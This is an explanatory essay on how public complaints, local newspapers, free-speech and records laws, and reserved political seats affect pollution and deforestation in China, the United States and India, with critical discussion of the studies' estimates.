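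### The citizen-appeals experiment

To test whether such complaints reduce pollution, Buntaine and colleagues used data from automatic monitors at 24,620 plants, which produce more than three-quarters of China's industrial emissions. The monitors record emissions every hour, and since 2013 regulators have had to publish the data in real time alongside each plant's legal limits. Outside contractors install the monitors, which are kept under video surveillance. In 2019 more than a third of the plants still broke their limits at least once.

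Nearly all the large plants that the researchers visited with inspectors already had the equipment they needed to comply. Some plants sometimes switched it off because it used a lot of energy. To punish a plant, a regulator had to confirm the violation on site, issue a warning, and come back a month later. The regulator could impose a large fine or shut the plant down only if the problem persisted.

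The researchers randomly assigned a seventh of the plants to a control group and did nothing about violations there. For another seventh, a volunteer responded to a violation with a public Weibo post that tagged the local environmental agency. For the remaining five-sevenths, a volunteer complained privately, by sending the agency a direct message, using the hotline or its website, or phoning the plant. Public and private complaints used much the same wording, and volunteers didn't say who they were.

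The experiment ran from May to December 2020. Each day a computer program flagged plants whose readings had exceeded their limits over the previous 24 hours. Twelve environmental science students, who didn't know which group a plant was in, then checked for false alarms, such as odd readings after production had stopped. They confirmed 5,366 of the 12,596 apparent violations. Volunteers from three environmental organisations filed 2,941 complaints, but none against the control group or for repeat violations within a week.

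| Group | Chance of a violation on a given day | Violation days per plant per year, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 0.94% | 3.4 |
| Private complaint | 0.71% | 2.6 |
| Public post | 0.36% | 1.3 |

Private complaints cut violations by about 25 percent, and public posts cut them by more than 60 percent. Public posts also reduced the concentration of sulphur dioxide in plants' emissions by 12.2 percent and that of organic waste in their water by 3.7 percent. With private complaints, these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement came from plants that had broken the limits in the weeks before the experiment. Pollution from plants in the public group often fell well below the legal limit rather than just under it, which is what one would expect if the plants had simply switched their filters back on.

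The researchers also paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. The other posts received fewer than one on average. The extra attention raised the regulator's chance of replying from 15.5 percent to about 22 percent and doubled the average length of its replies. It also made on-site investigations nearly 65 percent more likely.

Regulators might have responded to these complaints by neglecting other plants. To check, the researchers included 95 percent of plants in the complaint groups in some cities and 70 percent in others. Control plants were no dirtier in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in those cities' air was about 3.5 percent lower, though this estimate is only weakly significant. The air readings come from a separate network of monitors that the plants can't access, so the plants are unlikely to have merely tampered with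 their own readings. Before the *American Economic Review* published the study, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Reinstein and O'Garra, 2023) summarised an outside evaluation of it for The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research.

### Why public posts worked

Regulators had the data before anyone complained, and a private complaint gave them the same facts as a public one. But a public post also made discontent visible. Even a post that hardly anyone had read reminded officials that others might read it, and regulators told the researchers that protests could end a career.

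Buntaine and colleagues looked for other explanations. The posts did not prompt other people to file more complaints. Threatening to take a case to higher officials made no clear difference, perhaps because the ministry could already see every complaint made through the hotline. Privately telling both the plant and the regulator worked no better than telling one of them. Buntaine and colleagues cautiously conclude that public posts shift regulators' attention from growth to avoiding unrest. The behavior of environmental chiefs fits this account. Before the experiment, chiefs in the last three years of a five-year term, when promotion was closer, tolerated more violations than newer chiefs. Once the experiment began, the chiefs closer to promotion responded more strongly to public posts.

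In the rule for a single project, the posts raised s, the penalty that local regulators expected for known damage. The people posting could not punish officials themselves, as voters or courts can even when an official's superiors object. They relied on higher officials who dislike unrest and hold local ones responsible for it. If those higher officials stopped worrying about unrest, or became confident that they could suppress it, the same post would probably have much less effect.

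The experiment also supplied people who read the emissions data every day, which most neighbourhoods lack. Other citizens filed 271,859 pollution complaints while it was running, but only 2 percent concerned violations by the monitored plants. Most were about bad smells or dirty water nearby, which regulators often can't trace to a source. Environmental organisations can monitor the emissions data if the government lets them. One group in Jiangsu used the published data to file 1,579 complaints on Weibo in 2018.

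Officials at the August 2026 press conference described plans to use AI to find violations and to reduce unproductive site visits. That could help where nobody knows who is polluting. At the monitored plants, however, regulators could already see the violations and often did nothing until somebody complained publicly.

### The case for environmental authoritarianism

In the 1970s the economist Robert Heilbroner and the political scientist William Ophuls argued that environmental limits might require much stronger, less democratic government. They reasoned that an authoritarian government could impose sacrifices that voters would resist. In 2010 the political scientist Mark Beeson suggested that environmental damage might strengthen authoritarian rule in Asia, and that China's experience might make such rule look attractive. An autocracy may be able to act faster because it has fewer courts,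 legislators and objectors to deal with. It may also stick with a costly policy for longer because it needn't win the next election. China has followed three successive national air plans since 2013.

The political philosopher Ross Mittiga gave the argument a moral basis in 2022. He argued that a government's most basic claim to legitimacy is that it keeps people safe. If rights and freedoms prove incompatible with an effective response to climate change, he concluded, legitimacy may require a more authoritarian approach. Lazar and Wallace describe the proposal as giving experts the power to restrict speech that denies climate change and to keep people with unorthodox views on climate change out of office.

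The rule for a single project shows what a strict central government could achieve. In the earlier example, affected people rarely learned of the harm (p = 0.05), so the right side was only 1.05 against 5 on the left and the decision-maker approved the project. If the central government now sets a penalty of 0.02 for each of the 300 units of damage (c = 0.02), the right side becomes

(0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.02) × 300 = 7.05

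and the decision-maker refuses. Any c above about 0.013 would be enough, and nobody has to vote or even read a newspaper.

China's record offers only limited support for the idea that autocracies cut pollution faster than democracies. The "war on pollution" followed a year of unusually strong public criticism, so the central government may have been strict partly because people were angry. Democracies can also act quickly. West Germany cut sulphur dioxide in the 1980s about as fast as Beijing later cleaned up its air.

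Lazar and Wallace point out that Mittiga cites research showing that democracies do more about climate change. His claim is conditional, and the democracies that do more may still be doing too little, so this doesn't refute him. But he needs a reason to expect that an authoritarian government would do better, and that people who care about the climate would gain and keep power. Lazar and Wallace doubt both. They also reject temporary authoritarian rule through emergency powers, because those powers exist for sudden dangers that leave no time to pass a law. Climate change is urgent, but it has been under way for decades and will last for decades more.

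### When the penalty from above fails

The calculation with c = 0.02 assumes that the central government sees all the damage. If local officials hide a quarter of it, as Chinese cities seem to have done before monitoring was automated, the effective penalty drops to 0.015. The right side is then about 5.5, still just enough to stop the project. If they hide more than about a third, the project goes ahead. Lazar and Wallace argue that autocrats cause this problem themselves, because people who fear punishment don't report failures. They describe China as having "no accountability up or down". That overstates the problem for air pollution, since automatic monitors have made it harder to deceive the central government and public complaints do get results. But monitors and complaints work only on matters that the government allows people to measure and discuss.

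The central government also chooses which kinds of damage to punish. In the 1980s its main goal was growth, and local officials delivered it while causing enormous pollution. The one-child policy also had environmental arguments behind it. Song Jian, a rocket scientist influenced by Western warnings about overpopulation, told the leadership that the country faced disaster without it. The state enforced the policy with forced abortions and sterilisations, and the women who faced these measures could not vote out the leaders responsible. Lazar and Wallace think economic growth explains the fall in births better than the policy does.

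Air quality has also improved unevenly. Since 2020, it has improved the most in Beijing and the coal province of Shanxi, while PM2.5 has risen in parts of central and western China as steel, chemicals and coal power expanded there. National leaders live and work in Beijing, so their own exposure to pollution may have contributed to the capital's improvement, but it can't explain Shanxi's.

A penalty from above doesn't protect residents when the central government wants the polluting project. Dialogue Earth reports that China's coal supply grew by 23.8 percent between 2020 and 2025, partly because national policy favoured more reserve capacity and large coal bases. Fine-particle emissions from coal mining rose by 62.9 percent between 2020 and 2024. People living beside a mine can call the hotline about its dust, and the local agency may make the operator control it. But the agency can't change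 national coal policy, and residents have no way to remove the leaders who set it. Here c is zero, so the right side of the rule returns to 1.05 and the project goes ahead.

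## Newspapers, free-speech laws and factory emissions

When a local newspaper in the United States closes, its readers can still vote, sue and protest, but they learn less about what happens nearby. Comparing towns that lost a paper with similar towns that kept theirs can therefore isolate the effect of information better than comparing countries, where a free press and free elections usually come together. It doesn't isolate the effect completely, because people also use what they read when they vote. Much of this research concerns American factories, whose emissions the government has published plant by plant since the late 1980s.

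### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register in which US industrial plants report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release every year. Congress created it in 1986, after several chemical accidents, so that people could find out what nearby plants were emitting. A plant must report if it has at least ten workers, belongs to a covered industry and handles a listed chemical above a set amount, according to *Silencing Pollution* (Chen, Ke and Kuang, 2026). The list includes about 800 chemicals and 33 groups of chemicals that can cause cancer, other illnesses or serious environmental damage, but not carbon dioxide. American plants release around four billion pounds of toxic chemicals a year, according to *Green dies in darkness?* (Jiang and Kong, 2024).

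Releasing a listed chemical is not in itself illegal, and the register sets no limits, so the register can reduce pollution only if somebody reads it and reacts. Few residents look up the data themselves, and most have learned about them from the news.

The register also measures emissions by weight, although a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added hundreds of chemicals to the list, large firms reduced their total emissions but made no significant cut in the most harmful ones.

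### What a news story can cost a plant

The economist Pamela Campa set out a simple model of why a plant might fear the local paper in an early draft of her research, Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*. Residents value the plant's jobs and products, but they can't tell how much of the pollution around them comes from that plant. If a newspaper tells them, they buy less of what it makes. The plant therefore chooses the cleaner technology if

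P × L > C

where P is the chance that at least one newspaper reports the pollution, L is the profit the plant would then lose, and C is the extra cost of producing cleanly.

Suppose clean production costs an extra $1 million and a bad story would cost the plant $5 million. The plant cleans up if P, the chance that at least one newspaper runs the story, is above 0.2. With one nearby newspaper that has a 10 percent chance of running the story, P is 0.1 and the plant pollutes. With three such papers, each deciding independently, P is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, and the plant cleans up. In the rule for a single project, the newspapers raise p and the loss of customers is the penalty s.

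If the model is right, a lack of pollution stories doesn't prove that the press is weak, because plants stay clean where there are enough newspapers, so reporters have no pollution to expose.

Campa's draft compares two Chevron oil refineries that each released roughly a million pounds of toxic chemicals in 2003. One, in Contra Costa County, California, had several newspapers nearby. Within two days of the data being published, five articles had named it as one of the area's top polluters, and ten more appeared over the next five years. The other, in Jackson County, Mississippi, had one newspaper nearby, and its emissions got no coverage. By 2009 the Californian refinery had cut its releases by 50 percent and the Mississippi one by 7 percent. California also has stricter environmental rules, so this comparison alone can't show that press coverage caused the larger cut.

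*Press and leaks* (Campa, 2018) uses data on plants across the country from 1996 to 2009. Newspapers were more likely to report on plants near their own headquarters, and plants with more newspapers nearby had lower emissions. Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment* reports that a plant eight kilometres from four newspapers had 9 percent lower emissions than one the same distance from a single newspaper.

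Newspapers tend to be in places with educated, politically active residents, who might get plants to clean up without help from the press. To check, Campa repeated the analysis with universities in place of newspapers, since universities are in similar places. Plants near more universities were no cleaner.

Campa also followed plants before and after newspapers covered their emissions. Plants that made consumer goods cut their emissions by 29 percent relative to plants that got no coverage. Part of this drop could be due to chance if reporters picked plants that had just had an unusually bad year, but she found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before the coverage.

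Local papers reported the emissions of only 4 percent of the plants that ranked among their state's 20 biggest polluters, according to Pacific Standard. The link between nearby newspapers and lower emissions appeared only for plants in consumer industries, which suggests that those plants feared losing customers.

Single cases are hard to interpret even when the timing looks right. Pacific Standard describes a power plant in Somerset, Massachusetts, that released almost a million pounds of toxic chemicals in 2000. In 2002 a local paper named it the third-biggest emitter in the state, and data the plant submitted later that year showed only 400,000 pounds. But plants normally report each year's releases the following year. If those data covered 2001, the drop came before the article.

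### When newspapers close

Local newspaper circulation in the United States fell by nearly half over two decades, as Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2021) note in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*. They examined 33 daily newspaper closures between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 plants, shops and other facilities in 49 counties. Their data cover 26,450 violations of federal rules that led to penalties, mostly of at least $5,000. They compared each facility's record in the three years before and after its local paper closed with the records of facilities in the same state whose local papers survived.

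Heese and colleagues report that violations rose by 1.1 percent after a newspaper closure and penalties by 15.2 percent, but the real increase in violations was probably closer to 10 percent. Most facilities have no violations in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one to every count before taking logarithms. On that scale, going from no violations to one is a step of 0.69. If most of the change was of this kind, an average rise of 0.011 means about 1.6 extra violations a year for every 100 facilities (0.011 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.016), on top of the usual 16 or so. At the typical penalty of $15,000, these extra violations would also account for nearly all of the 15.2 percent rise in penalties. Heese and colleagues infer that violations became more serious after closures, but their figures can be explained without that.

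More than half of these violations concerned workplace safety, so they are a limited measure of pollution. At 862 of the facilities, which also appear in the Toxics Release Inventory, toxic releases rose by about 18 percent after a newspaper closed.

A declining local economy might cause both newspaper closures and factory violations. Heese and colleagues therefore used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took revenue from newspapers as it expanded from city to city. Its arrival made closures more likely but gave factories no obvious reason to break rules. Closures that followed its arrival also led to more violations. The effect was concentrated in counties with few local newspapers and among larger firms, which reporters watch more closely.

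Jiang and Kong compared plants in counties that lost a newspaper with plants that the same firm owned elsewhere. This rules out changes in a firm's overall policy as the cause, such as a new owner who cares less about pollution. Emissions rose by 10 percent where the newspaper closed, because plants emitted more toxic chemicals per unit of output, not because they produced more. The spread of online media did not make up for the loss. Campa suggests this is because a website with readers all over the world has little incentive to cover one local factory.

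The two studies find effects in the same direction, but they probably cover many of the same closures, so they are not fully independent. Heese and colleagues also warn that firms may have moved some misconduct from watched facilities to unwatched ones, in which case the closures changed the location of the harm more than the amount.

### Laws that protect critics

A company can also silence critics by suing them, in what lawyers call a "strategic lawsuit against public participation" (SLAPP). The company doesn't need to win, because the legal costs and stress are enough to make most people stop talking. Donald Trump said of his defamation suit against the author of a book about him, "I did it to make his life miserable." Oil and farming companies have brought defamation and racketeering claims against environmental groups and news organisations.

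California passed the first law against these suits in 1992. In an early case, the sponsor of a community project sued a resident for defamation after the resident spoke out against the project and urged an employer to withdraw its support. The court dismissed the claims early and made the sponsor pay the resident's legal fees. These laws usually also pause the exchange of documents and testimony while a judge considers dismissal, since that stage is expensive. More than 30 states had such a law by 2019, though some protect only statements made to government bodies.

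Chen and colleagues compared firms based in states that passed such a law with firms based in states that had not yet done so, from five years before each law to five years after. They assigned each firm to the state of its headquarters because courts usually apply the law of the suing company's home state. Their sample has 118,287 firm-years from 1990 to 2019, but at least 70,000 of these are repeats, because the same firm can serve as a comparison for several laws. The 1,600 firms in the sample could supply at most 48,000 different firm-years over the 30 years. Only about 3.5 percent of the observations, or some 4,100, come from firms after their state's law took effect.

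Total toxic releases fell by about 41 percent after a free-speech law passed, and releases per dollar of sales fell by about 18 percent. Environmental news coverage increased, especially negative coverage. Firms did more to avoid creating toxic waste, and they treated or recycled more of what remained. The drop in releases was larger in states with more environmental groups and among firms that sold to the government. It was smaller where executives' pay depended more on short-term results.

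The 41 percent figure seems too high. Average releases per firm in the whole sample fell by only about a third between 1990 and 2019, so a single law about lawsuits would have cut releases more than three decades of new technology and regulation did. The two estimates also seem inconsistent. If releases fell to 59 percent of their old level and releases per dollar of sales fell to 82 percent, sales must have fallen to about 72 percent (0.59 ÷ 0.82), yet Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in production or employment. The mismatch may come from how the analysis treats firms with very small releases. The 18 percent figure is more plausible, though it too would be inflated if the states that passed these laws were tightening environmental policy around the same time.

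### Access to government records

The Toxics Release Inventory lists the releases that companies report for each plant, but not whether inspectors visited, what they found or why they let the plant keep operating. Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request government records of these inspections and decisions.

In *Freedom of Information and Corporate Pollution*, Cordis, Hsu and colleagues (2025) scored each state's freedom-of-information law on ten features, such as a limit on fees, a 15-day deadline for replies, and penalties for agencies that refuse to comply. Scores ranged from 1 to 9. They then compared a firm's releases in a state that had changed its law with releases by the same firm and other firms in states that had not.

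In the main estimates, a one-point rise in the score went with a drop of about 3.7 percent in a firm's toxic releases in that state, although the figure in the draft's introduction is about 5 percent. Cordis and colleagues also matched 396 pairs of plants in the same industry that were within 100 kilometres of each other but on opposite sides of a state border, since such plants share much the same local economy. Stronger laws again went with lower releases.

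The effect was concentrated in states with more corruption and more lenient environmental policy. This makes sense if the records mainly expose officials who have been protecting a polluter. In Woburn, Massachusetts, for example, Mike and Linda Raymond used their state's law in 2004 to uncover an unpublicised plan to expand a landfill, and public outcry stopped it. In Flint, Michigan, campaigners and university researchers obtained records showing that the state's environmental agency had let treatment against pipe corrosion lapse, but the records exposed the harm only after people had been drinking the water.

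States with stronger laws also received more requests for environmental records, and more requests were associated with less pollution. Cordis and colleagues cite research showing that most requests to the federal EPA came from businesses, such as consultants who sell information to people buying land. These requests could still deter pollution, since contaminated land is worth less.

### China's county newspapers

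Chinese newspapers belong to the state, but many depend on advertising, which supplied at least 70 percent of their income by the late 1990s. Stories about pollution were seldom censored, so factories that wanted to keep their pollution out of the paper had a reason to pay "hush money," and some did.

In 2003 China's central government withdrew the licences of more than 80 percent of county-level dailies, and their number fell from 325 in 2002 to 75 in 2004. Higher authorities often required township and village governments to subscribe to these papers. Beijing wanted to ease the financial burden on farmers and reduce rural protest, aims unrelated to pollution.

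*Media Competition, Media Capture, and Pollution in China* (Cheng and He, 2024) compares factories in cities that lost county papers with factories in other cities in the same province, from 1999 to 2009. It measures pollution by chemical oxygen demand, which indicates how much organic waste is in the water. Pollution fell after the closures, both in total and per unit of output, whereas the American evidence would suggest a rise.

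Cheng and He think the surviving newspapers became harder to bribe. In their model, factories buy silence from newspapers much as they might buy any other product, and newspapers with fewer competitors charge more. The newspapers' mark-up is given by

(price − cost) / price = 1 / (ε × N)

where N is the number of newspapers and ε measures how strongly factories cut back when the price rises. Suppose ε is 2, so that a 1 percent rise in the price makes factories buy about 2 percent less silence. With five newspapers, the mark-up is a tenth of the price, and silence sells for 1.11 times what it costs the newspapers to provide. With one newspaper, the mark-up is half the price, and silence sells for twice its cost. Factories then buy about 69 percent less of it, so more pollution reaches the public.

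This contradicts Campa's model, in which each extra newspaper makes exposure more likely. The two differ over the effect of a single story. If one story informs everybody, a factory has to buy every paper's silence, and the plan fails if one refuses. If each paper has its own readers, or if a factory only needs to limit the number of bad stories, it gains from silencing even some of the papers, and competition makes each paper's silence cheaper.

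Cheng and He's other results support the bribery explanation. After the closures, the remaining newspapers published more criticism of polluting firms, and the total number of such articles rose in the affected cities. Pollution fell mainly in cities where fewer of the newspapers had been easy to influence before the reform. State-owned firms and large polluters, which presumably had more power over the press, changed less. Mei, Strömberg and Wu found in *Media Capture in China* that firms involved in misconduct bought more newspaper advertising, and that commercial papers and papers in competitive markets were more open to this influence.

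The closures may also have reduced pollution by removing newspapers whose owners had their own reasons to keep it out of the news. County governments owned the county papers and relied on local factories for jobs and taxes. Many of the surviving papers belonged to higher levels of government, which depended less on any one factory. Pollution might then have fallen even if the price of a newspaper's silence had stayed the same.

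American newspapers face similar pressures. Advertising brings in about 60 percent of local papers' revenue, and Heese and colleagues cite research that found these papers slant their coverage in favour of local advertisers. Another study they cite found the local press reluctant to criticise the chemical company DuPont over an environmental scandal. Readers may not welcome such stories either if the polluter is the town's largest employer.

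The American and Chinese results may differ because of which newspapers, if any, remained after the closures. The American effect was strongest where few or no other newspapers were left. Chinese cities averaged about five newspapers before the reform, which mostly removed those that were easiest to buy. If five papers each have a 10 percent chance of reporting a spill, the chance that at least one reports it is 41 percent. With two papers that each have a 30 percent chance, it is 51 percent. A city can therefore become better informed after losing most of its newspapers if the remaining ones are independent enough of the polluters.

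Cheng and He warn against applying their result to political news. A government that can close 250 newspapers to save farmers money can use the same power against newspapers that criticise it. Some of the improvement also came with reduced economic activity, since the number of new firms in industries that produce a lot of organic waste fell by 11 percent.

Even a controlled press may help reduce air pollution. CERDI (2025), a French development research centre, describes a study that found less air pollution in Chinese towns where environmental news was more negative in tone. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiment in which public posts on Weibo made regulators act.

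### Can the emissions figures be trusted?

The American studies share a weakness because plants report their own figures to the Toxics Release Inventory. Chen and colleagues point out that submitting false figures is a crime, that the EPA checks for errors, and that earlier research found no systematic misreporting. Cordis and colleagues add that the EPA fines plants for false reports and not for high releases, so plants have no need to hide anything. That argument is weak here because the theory is that a plant loses customers and goodwill when it reports high releases.

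Suppose a plant emits 110 tonnes a year but reports only 100 while the local newspaper covers it. If the paper closes and the plant starts reporting the full 110, its reported emissions rise by 10 percent, the same increase Jiang and Kong found, although its actual emissions have not changed. The error could also run the other way. If plants underreport when nobody is watching them, the true effect of a closure would be larger than the data show.

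Many plants also estimate their emissions instead of measuring them. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution. Real Emissions Are Far Worse* summarises a ProPublica investigation, which found that air monitors at coke works and chemical plants showed far higher emissions than the official estimates.

*When the Press Falls Silent* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that firms were also more likely to exaggerate their environmental record after a local newspaper closed, especially large firms with good reputations. But Min Kim and Roger White found that firms did not become less open with investors after losing a local paper, as reported in W. P. Carey magazine's *Extra, extra*. These findings are compatible because investors can punish a firm for hiding bad news by selling its shares, while people living beside its factory may never find out.

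The data on violations avoid some of these problems because government agencies compile them, but they include only violations that officials detected. If reporters used to tip off inspectors, more violations would go undetected after a newspaper's closure, and the true increase would be larger than the recorded one.

A better check is to measure the air itself. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) studied firms whose investors pressed them to pollute less. These firms reported lower emissions, and air quality near their plants improved, so the reductions were probably real. The same test could show whether newspapers make the air cleaner, but it needs monitors near the plants. According to ProPublica, the Trump administration has halted rules that would have required more than 130 industrial plants to install them.

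## Elections and forests in India and the tropics

Elections can slow deforestation, but they can also speed it up, because clearing forest gives nearby voters land and jobs. Comparisons between countries have found both outcomes. Studies within single countries can show more about why, because they follow the same places before and after an election or a change in the law. In India, tree cover rose after parliament reserved village council seats for people who live off the forest. In Indonesia and Brazil, politicians who needed votes or campaign money allowed more clearing.

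### India's law of 1996

"Scheduled Tribes" is the Indian legal category for some 700 indigenous groups with about 104 million members. They are among the poorest people in the country, and many live in or near forests. Governments and companies have often forced them out to make way for mines, dams and factories.

In 1993 India began setting up elected councils for villages, blocks and districts. The reform left out the Scheduled Areas, regions with special constitutional status because many members of Scheduled Tribes live there. Parliament extended the councils to these areas in 1996 with the Panchayats (Extension to Scheduled Areas) Act, known as PESA. The act permanently reserved every council chair and at least half the seats for Scheduled Tribe members, whereas a village elsewhere might reserve its chair for them for one five-year term and then open it to others. PESA also gave village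 assemblies a say over mining licences and rights over "minor forest produce", such as bamboo and the tendu leaves used to make cigarettes.

In *Representation and Forest Conservation*, Gulzar, Lal and Pasquale (2023) used the law to test whether such representation protects forests. The nine states with Scheduled Areas held their first elections under PESA in different years, and Jharkhand did not hold its first until 2010. Each state had to wait for its existing councils' terms to end, so the election dates probably had little to do with the condition of the forest. The study's preferred difference-in-differences model compares the change in Scheduled Areas after the first election with the change over the same years elsewhere in the same state, and allows each place its own long-run trend.

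Gulzar and colleagues measured forest with two satellite datasets. The first estimates the share of ground under trees taller than five metres, in squares somewhat larger than a village. The second records the year in which each 30-metre square lost its trees, but it starts in 2001, after several states had already held their elections. They left out places with almost no forest to lose. Their main sample is the more forested half of the larger squares. Because this part of India is dry and heavily farmed, that half includes any square with more than about 2 percent tree cover in 1990.

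### What the 3 percent measures

Gulzar and colleagues report that PESA raised tree canopy by an average of 3 percent a year. The canopy index, which runs from 0 to 100, averaged 12.3 in the Scheduled Areas. After the first election it was 0.36 points, or 3 percent, higher than it would otherwise have been. That is about a third of a hectare of extra canopy per 100 hectares of land.

The analysis compares the level of canopy in each year, so 3 percent "a year" means that an average year after the election had 3 percent more canopy than expected. It doesn't mean that the canopy grew by 3 percent every year, which would have expanded it by more than half in 15 years.

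The size of the effect also depends on the method. Without a separate trend for each place, the estimate falls to between 0.12 and 0.15 points, or about 1 percent, and the lower figure could be due to chance. When Gulzar and colleagues instead matched each Scheduled square with others that had a similar history of forest cover and economic growth, the estimate was larger than 3 percent.

In the second dataset, villages in Scheduled Areas lost an average of 0.13 hectares of forest a year, and the preferred estimate is that PESA reduced this loss by 0.07 hectares, or about half. The margin of error for the reduction ranges from almost zero to nearly the whole loss, and one of the other estimates shows no clear reduction. The evidence that PESA helped is therefore fairly good, but the exact figures are very uncertain.

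### Seats, councils and forest rights

PESA introduced councils and reserved seats at the same time, so either could have protected the forests. To separate the two effects, Gulzar and colleagues looked at rural areas not covered by PESA in the same nine states, which had gained councils a few years earlier but without permanently reserved seats. Forest cover there did not improve and may have shrunk slightly. These areas had less forest to begin with, but the result was the same in their more wooded parts.

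Jharkhand allows a cleaner comparison because legal disputes delayed its council elections until 2010, when the whole state held them for the first time. Scheduled and non-Scheduled Areas therefore got councils at the same time, but only the Scheduled Areas got permanent quotas. Deforestation fell sharply in the Scheduled Areas, although average tree cover didn't change. The fall still can't be attributed to the quotas alone, because PESA's extra powers over mining and forest produce also applied only there.

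The later Forest Rights Act of 2006 allowed Scheduled Tribes and other forest dwellers to claim land, collect forest produce and manage local forests, but it did not give them elected seats. The government's Forest Department had opposed the act, predicting that it would destroy the forests. Gulzar and colleagues found that after the act took effect in 2008, forest cover changed no differently in Scheduled Areas than elsewhere. They conclude that legal rights are not enough without political power. But the act applied in both kinds of area, so their comparison would not detect an effect that was the same in both. They acknowledge that measuring the act's full effect might require a different study design.

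### Why the seats might have saved trees

The most plausible reason is that many Scheduled Tribe households earn money from standing trees. In the Rahu group of villages in Maharashtra, villagers gained recognised rights over 1,300 hectares of forest in 2016 and began to sell its bamboo and tendu leaves. They drew up a harvesting plan and patrolled for fires and timber thieves. Rahu relied on both PESA and the Forest Rights Act, which suggests that the rights were more useful to villages that also had a council to exercise them.

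Mines threaten that income. Before PESA, forests close to mines were disappearing fastest, and after the first elections these forests improved the most. Mining disputes also became about 13 percent more likely to break out in the more forested areas. This estimate is only weakly significant, and it comes from a database that draws on local researchers and newspapers, so some of the rise could reflect disputes that had previously gone unreported. Still, the two findings together suggest that villagers used the councils to resist mining companies.

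A seat reserved for Scheduled Tribes could go to someone who wants to keep the trees or to someone who wants to sell them. Research in Jharkhand found that richer members of these communities wanted to sell timber, while poorer ones needed the forest for things they could gather.

### A different result in Chhattisgarh

India also reserves seats for Scheduled Tribes in state assemblies. In Chhattisgarh, where forest covers about 41 percent of the land, they hold 29 of the 90 seats. Agarwal, Roy and Sharma, in *Can indigenous political representation improve forest conservation* (2026), compared villages in the state that had a reserved assembly seat, a reserved council under PESA, both or neither. The assembly constituencies changed in 2008, so some villages gained a reserved seat that year and others lost one.

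The table compares each group with villages that never had either kind of reservation. The outcome is the chance that forest expanded by at least 5 percent of the village's land between 2001 and 2019. About 18 percent of all villages gained that much forest. The comparisons control for poverty, roads, population growth, the share of Scheduled Tribes and several other differences.

| What was reserved | Villages | Scheduled Tribe share of population, 2001 | Difference in the chance of a gain (percentage points) |
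|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly seat only, from 2009 | 149 | 52% | +19.7 |
| Assembly seat from 2009, and council | 259 | 62% | +5.8 |
| Assembly seat throughout, and council | 6,362 | 72% | +3.5 |
| Assembly seat only, throughout | 1,037 | 82% | +2.7 |
| Council only | 574 | 47% | −5.5 |
| Assembly seat only, until 2008 | 778 | 56% | −11.1 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that reserved assembly seats helped but that reserved councils alone did not. To explain the difference, they interviewed two serving Scheduled Tribe legislators and an associate of a third. Legislators control development funds and can press the forest department to remove illegal settlers. They also pay to restore sacred groves, where custom forbids felling, and the third legislator reportedly spent half of his money from a mining fund on them. A village chair has much less money and influence. This evidence is weak because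 it comes from only three interviews, and politicians tend to speak well of their own work.

Government tree planting doesn't explain the pattern, because recorded plantations accounted for less than 1 percent of the new forest in villages with reserved assembly seats after 2009, and 2 percent elsewhere.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the setting does not suit standard methods for establishing cause. The largest benefit comes from only 149 villages. Villages with any reservation gained an average of 22.7 hectares of forest, four times as much as the others, but they also started with three times as much. Relative to the forest they started with, they gained 22 percent and the others 17 percent. Between 2001 and 2008, villages that had only a reserved assembly seat, and were about to lose it, lost forest faster than villages with no reservation.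 Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to disorder in a newly created state, whose forest policies took years to have any effect, but the villages with no reservation were in the same state.

The evidence that reserved councils do poorly is also not very firm. Between 2009 and 2019, forest grew by about 27 percent in villages with only a reserved council and by 26 percent in villages with nothing reserved. The villages with only a reserved council fall behind mainly when Agarwal and colleagues adjust for other differences or match similar villages in pairs.

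### Reconciling the two studies

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Chhattisgarh, about nine in ten villages with a reserved council also lie in a reserved assembly constituency, and forest spread more in those villages than in villages with neither. The dispute is about the remaining tenth, which have a reserved council but lie outside a reserved constituency. Gulzar and colleagues did not analyze such villages separately, so a bad result in a few of them could easily go unnoticed in an average for nine states.

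Agarwal and colleagues suggest that some of the effect the earlier study attributed to councils came from reserved assembly seats. This can't be the whole explanation, because India had reserved assembly seats for decades before PESA. Those seats alone wouldn't make tree cover rise just after the first council elections, except perhaps where the 2008 boundary changes came at about the same time. But a council may well achieve more when a sympathetic legislator supports it.

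Chhattisgarh was also slow to give the councils real power. It began to apply PESA in earnest only around 2008 and issued the detailed rules in 2022, after the study period ended. A chair with no authority over the forest provides representation but can decide little, and councils in some other states probably had more authority.

The difference in power between a legislator and a village chair seems a better explanation than the villages' population mix, which Agarwal and colleagues also raise. They point out that Scheduled Tribes make up less than half the population of the council-only villages, so a chair there has to please many people who may want the land for something else. That is plausible, but the villages with only an assembly seat from 2009 were nearly as mixed and did best.

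### Forest as a gift to voters

Elsewhere, competitive elections have been associated with more deforestation. In *Democratization, Elections, and Public Goods*, Sanford (2023) combined satellite data with the results of more than 1,000 national elections between 1982 and 2016. Countries that became democratic lost an extra 0.8 percentage points of their forest cover each year. In years with a close election, the loss was over 1 point higher than in years without an election. Among election years, a 10-point narrower winning margin was associated with 0.7 points more forest loss.

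The proposed explanation is that handing out cleared land can win a politician more votes than protecting the forest. A standing forest filters water, prevents floods and shelters the insects that pollinate crops, but these benefits come slowly and are spread among many people, few of whom credit a politician for them. A family that receives a plot of cleared land benefits at once and knows which politician provided it. The grant needs no tax money, because most of the world's forest is public land. If the grant was informal, a rival who wins might cancel it, so the family has a strong reason to vote. Politicians have more reason to hand out forest land now if they fear losing than if they are sure of winning and can save it for later.

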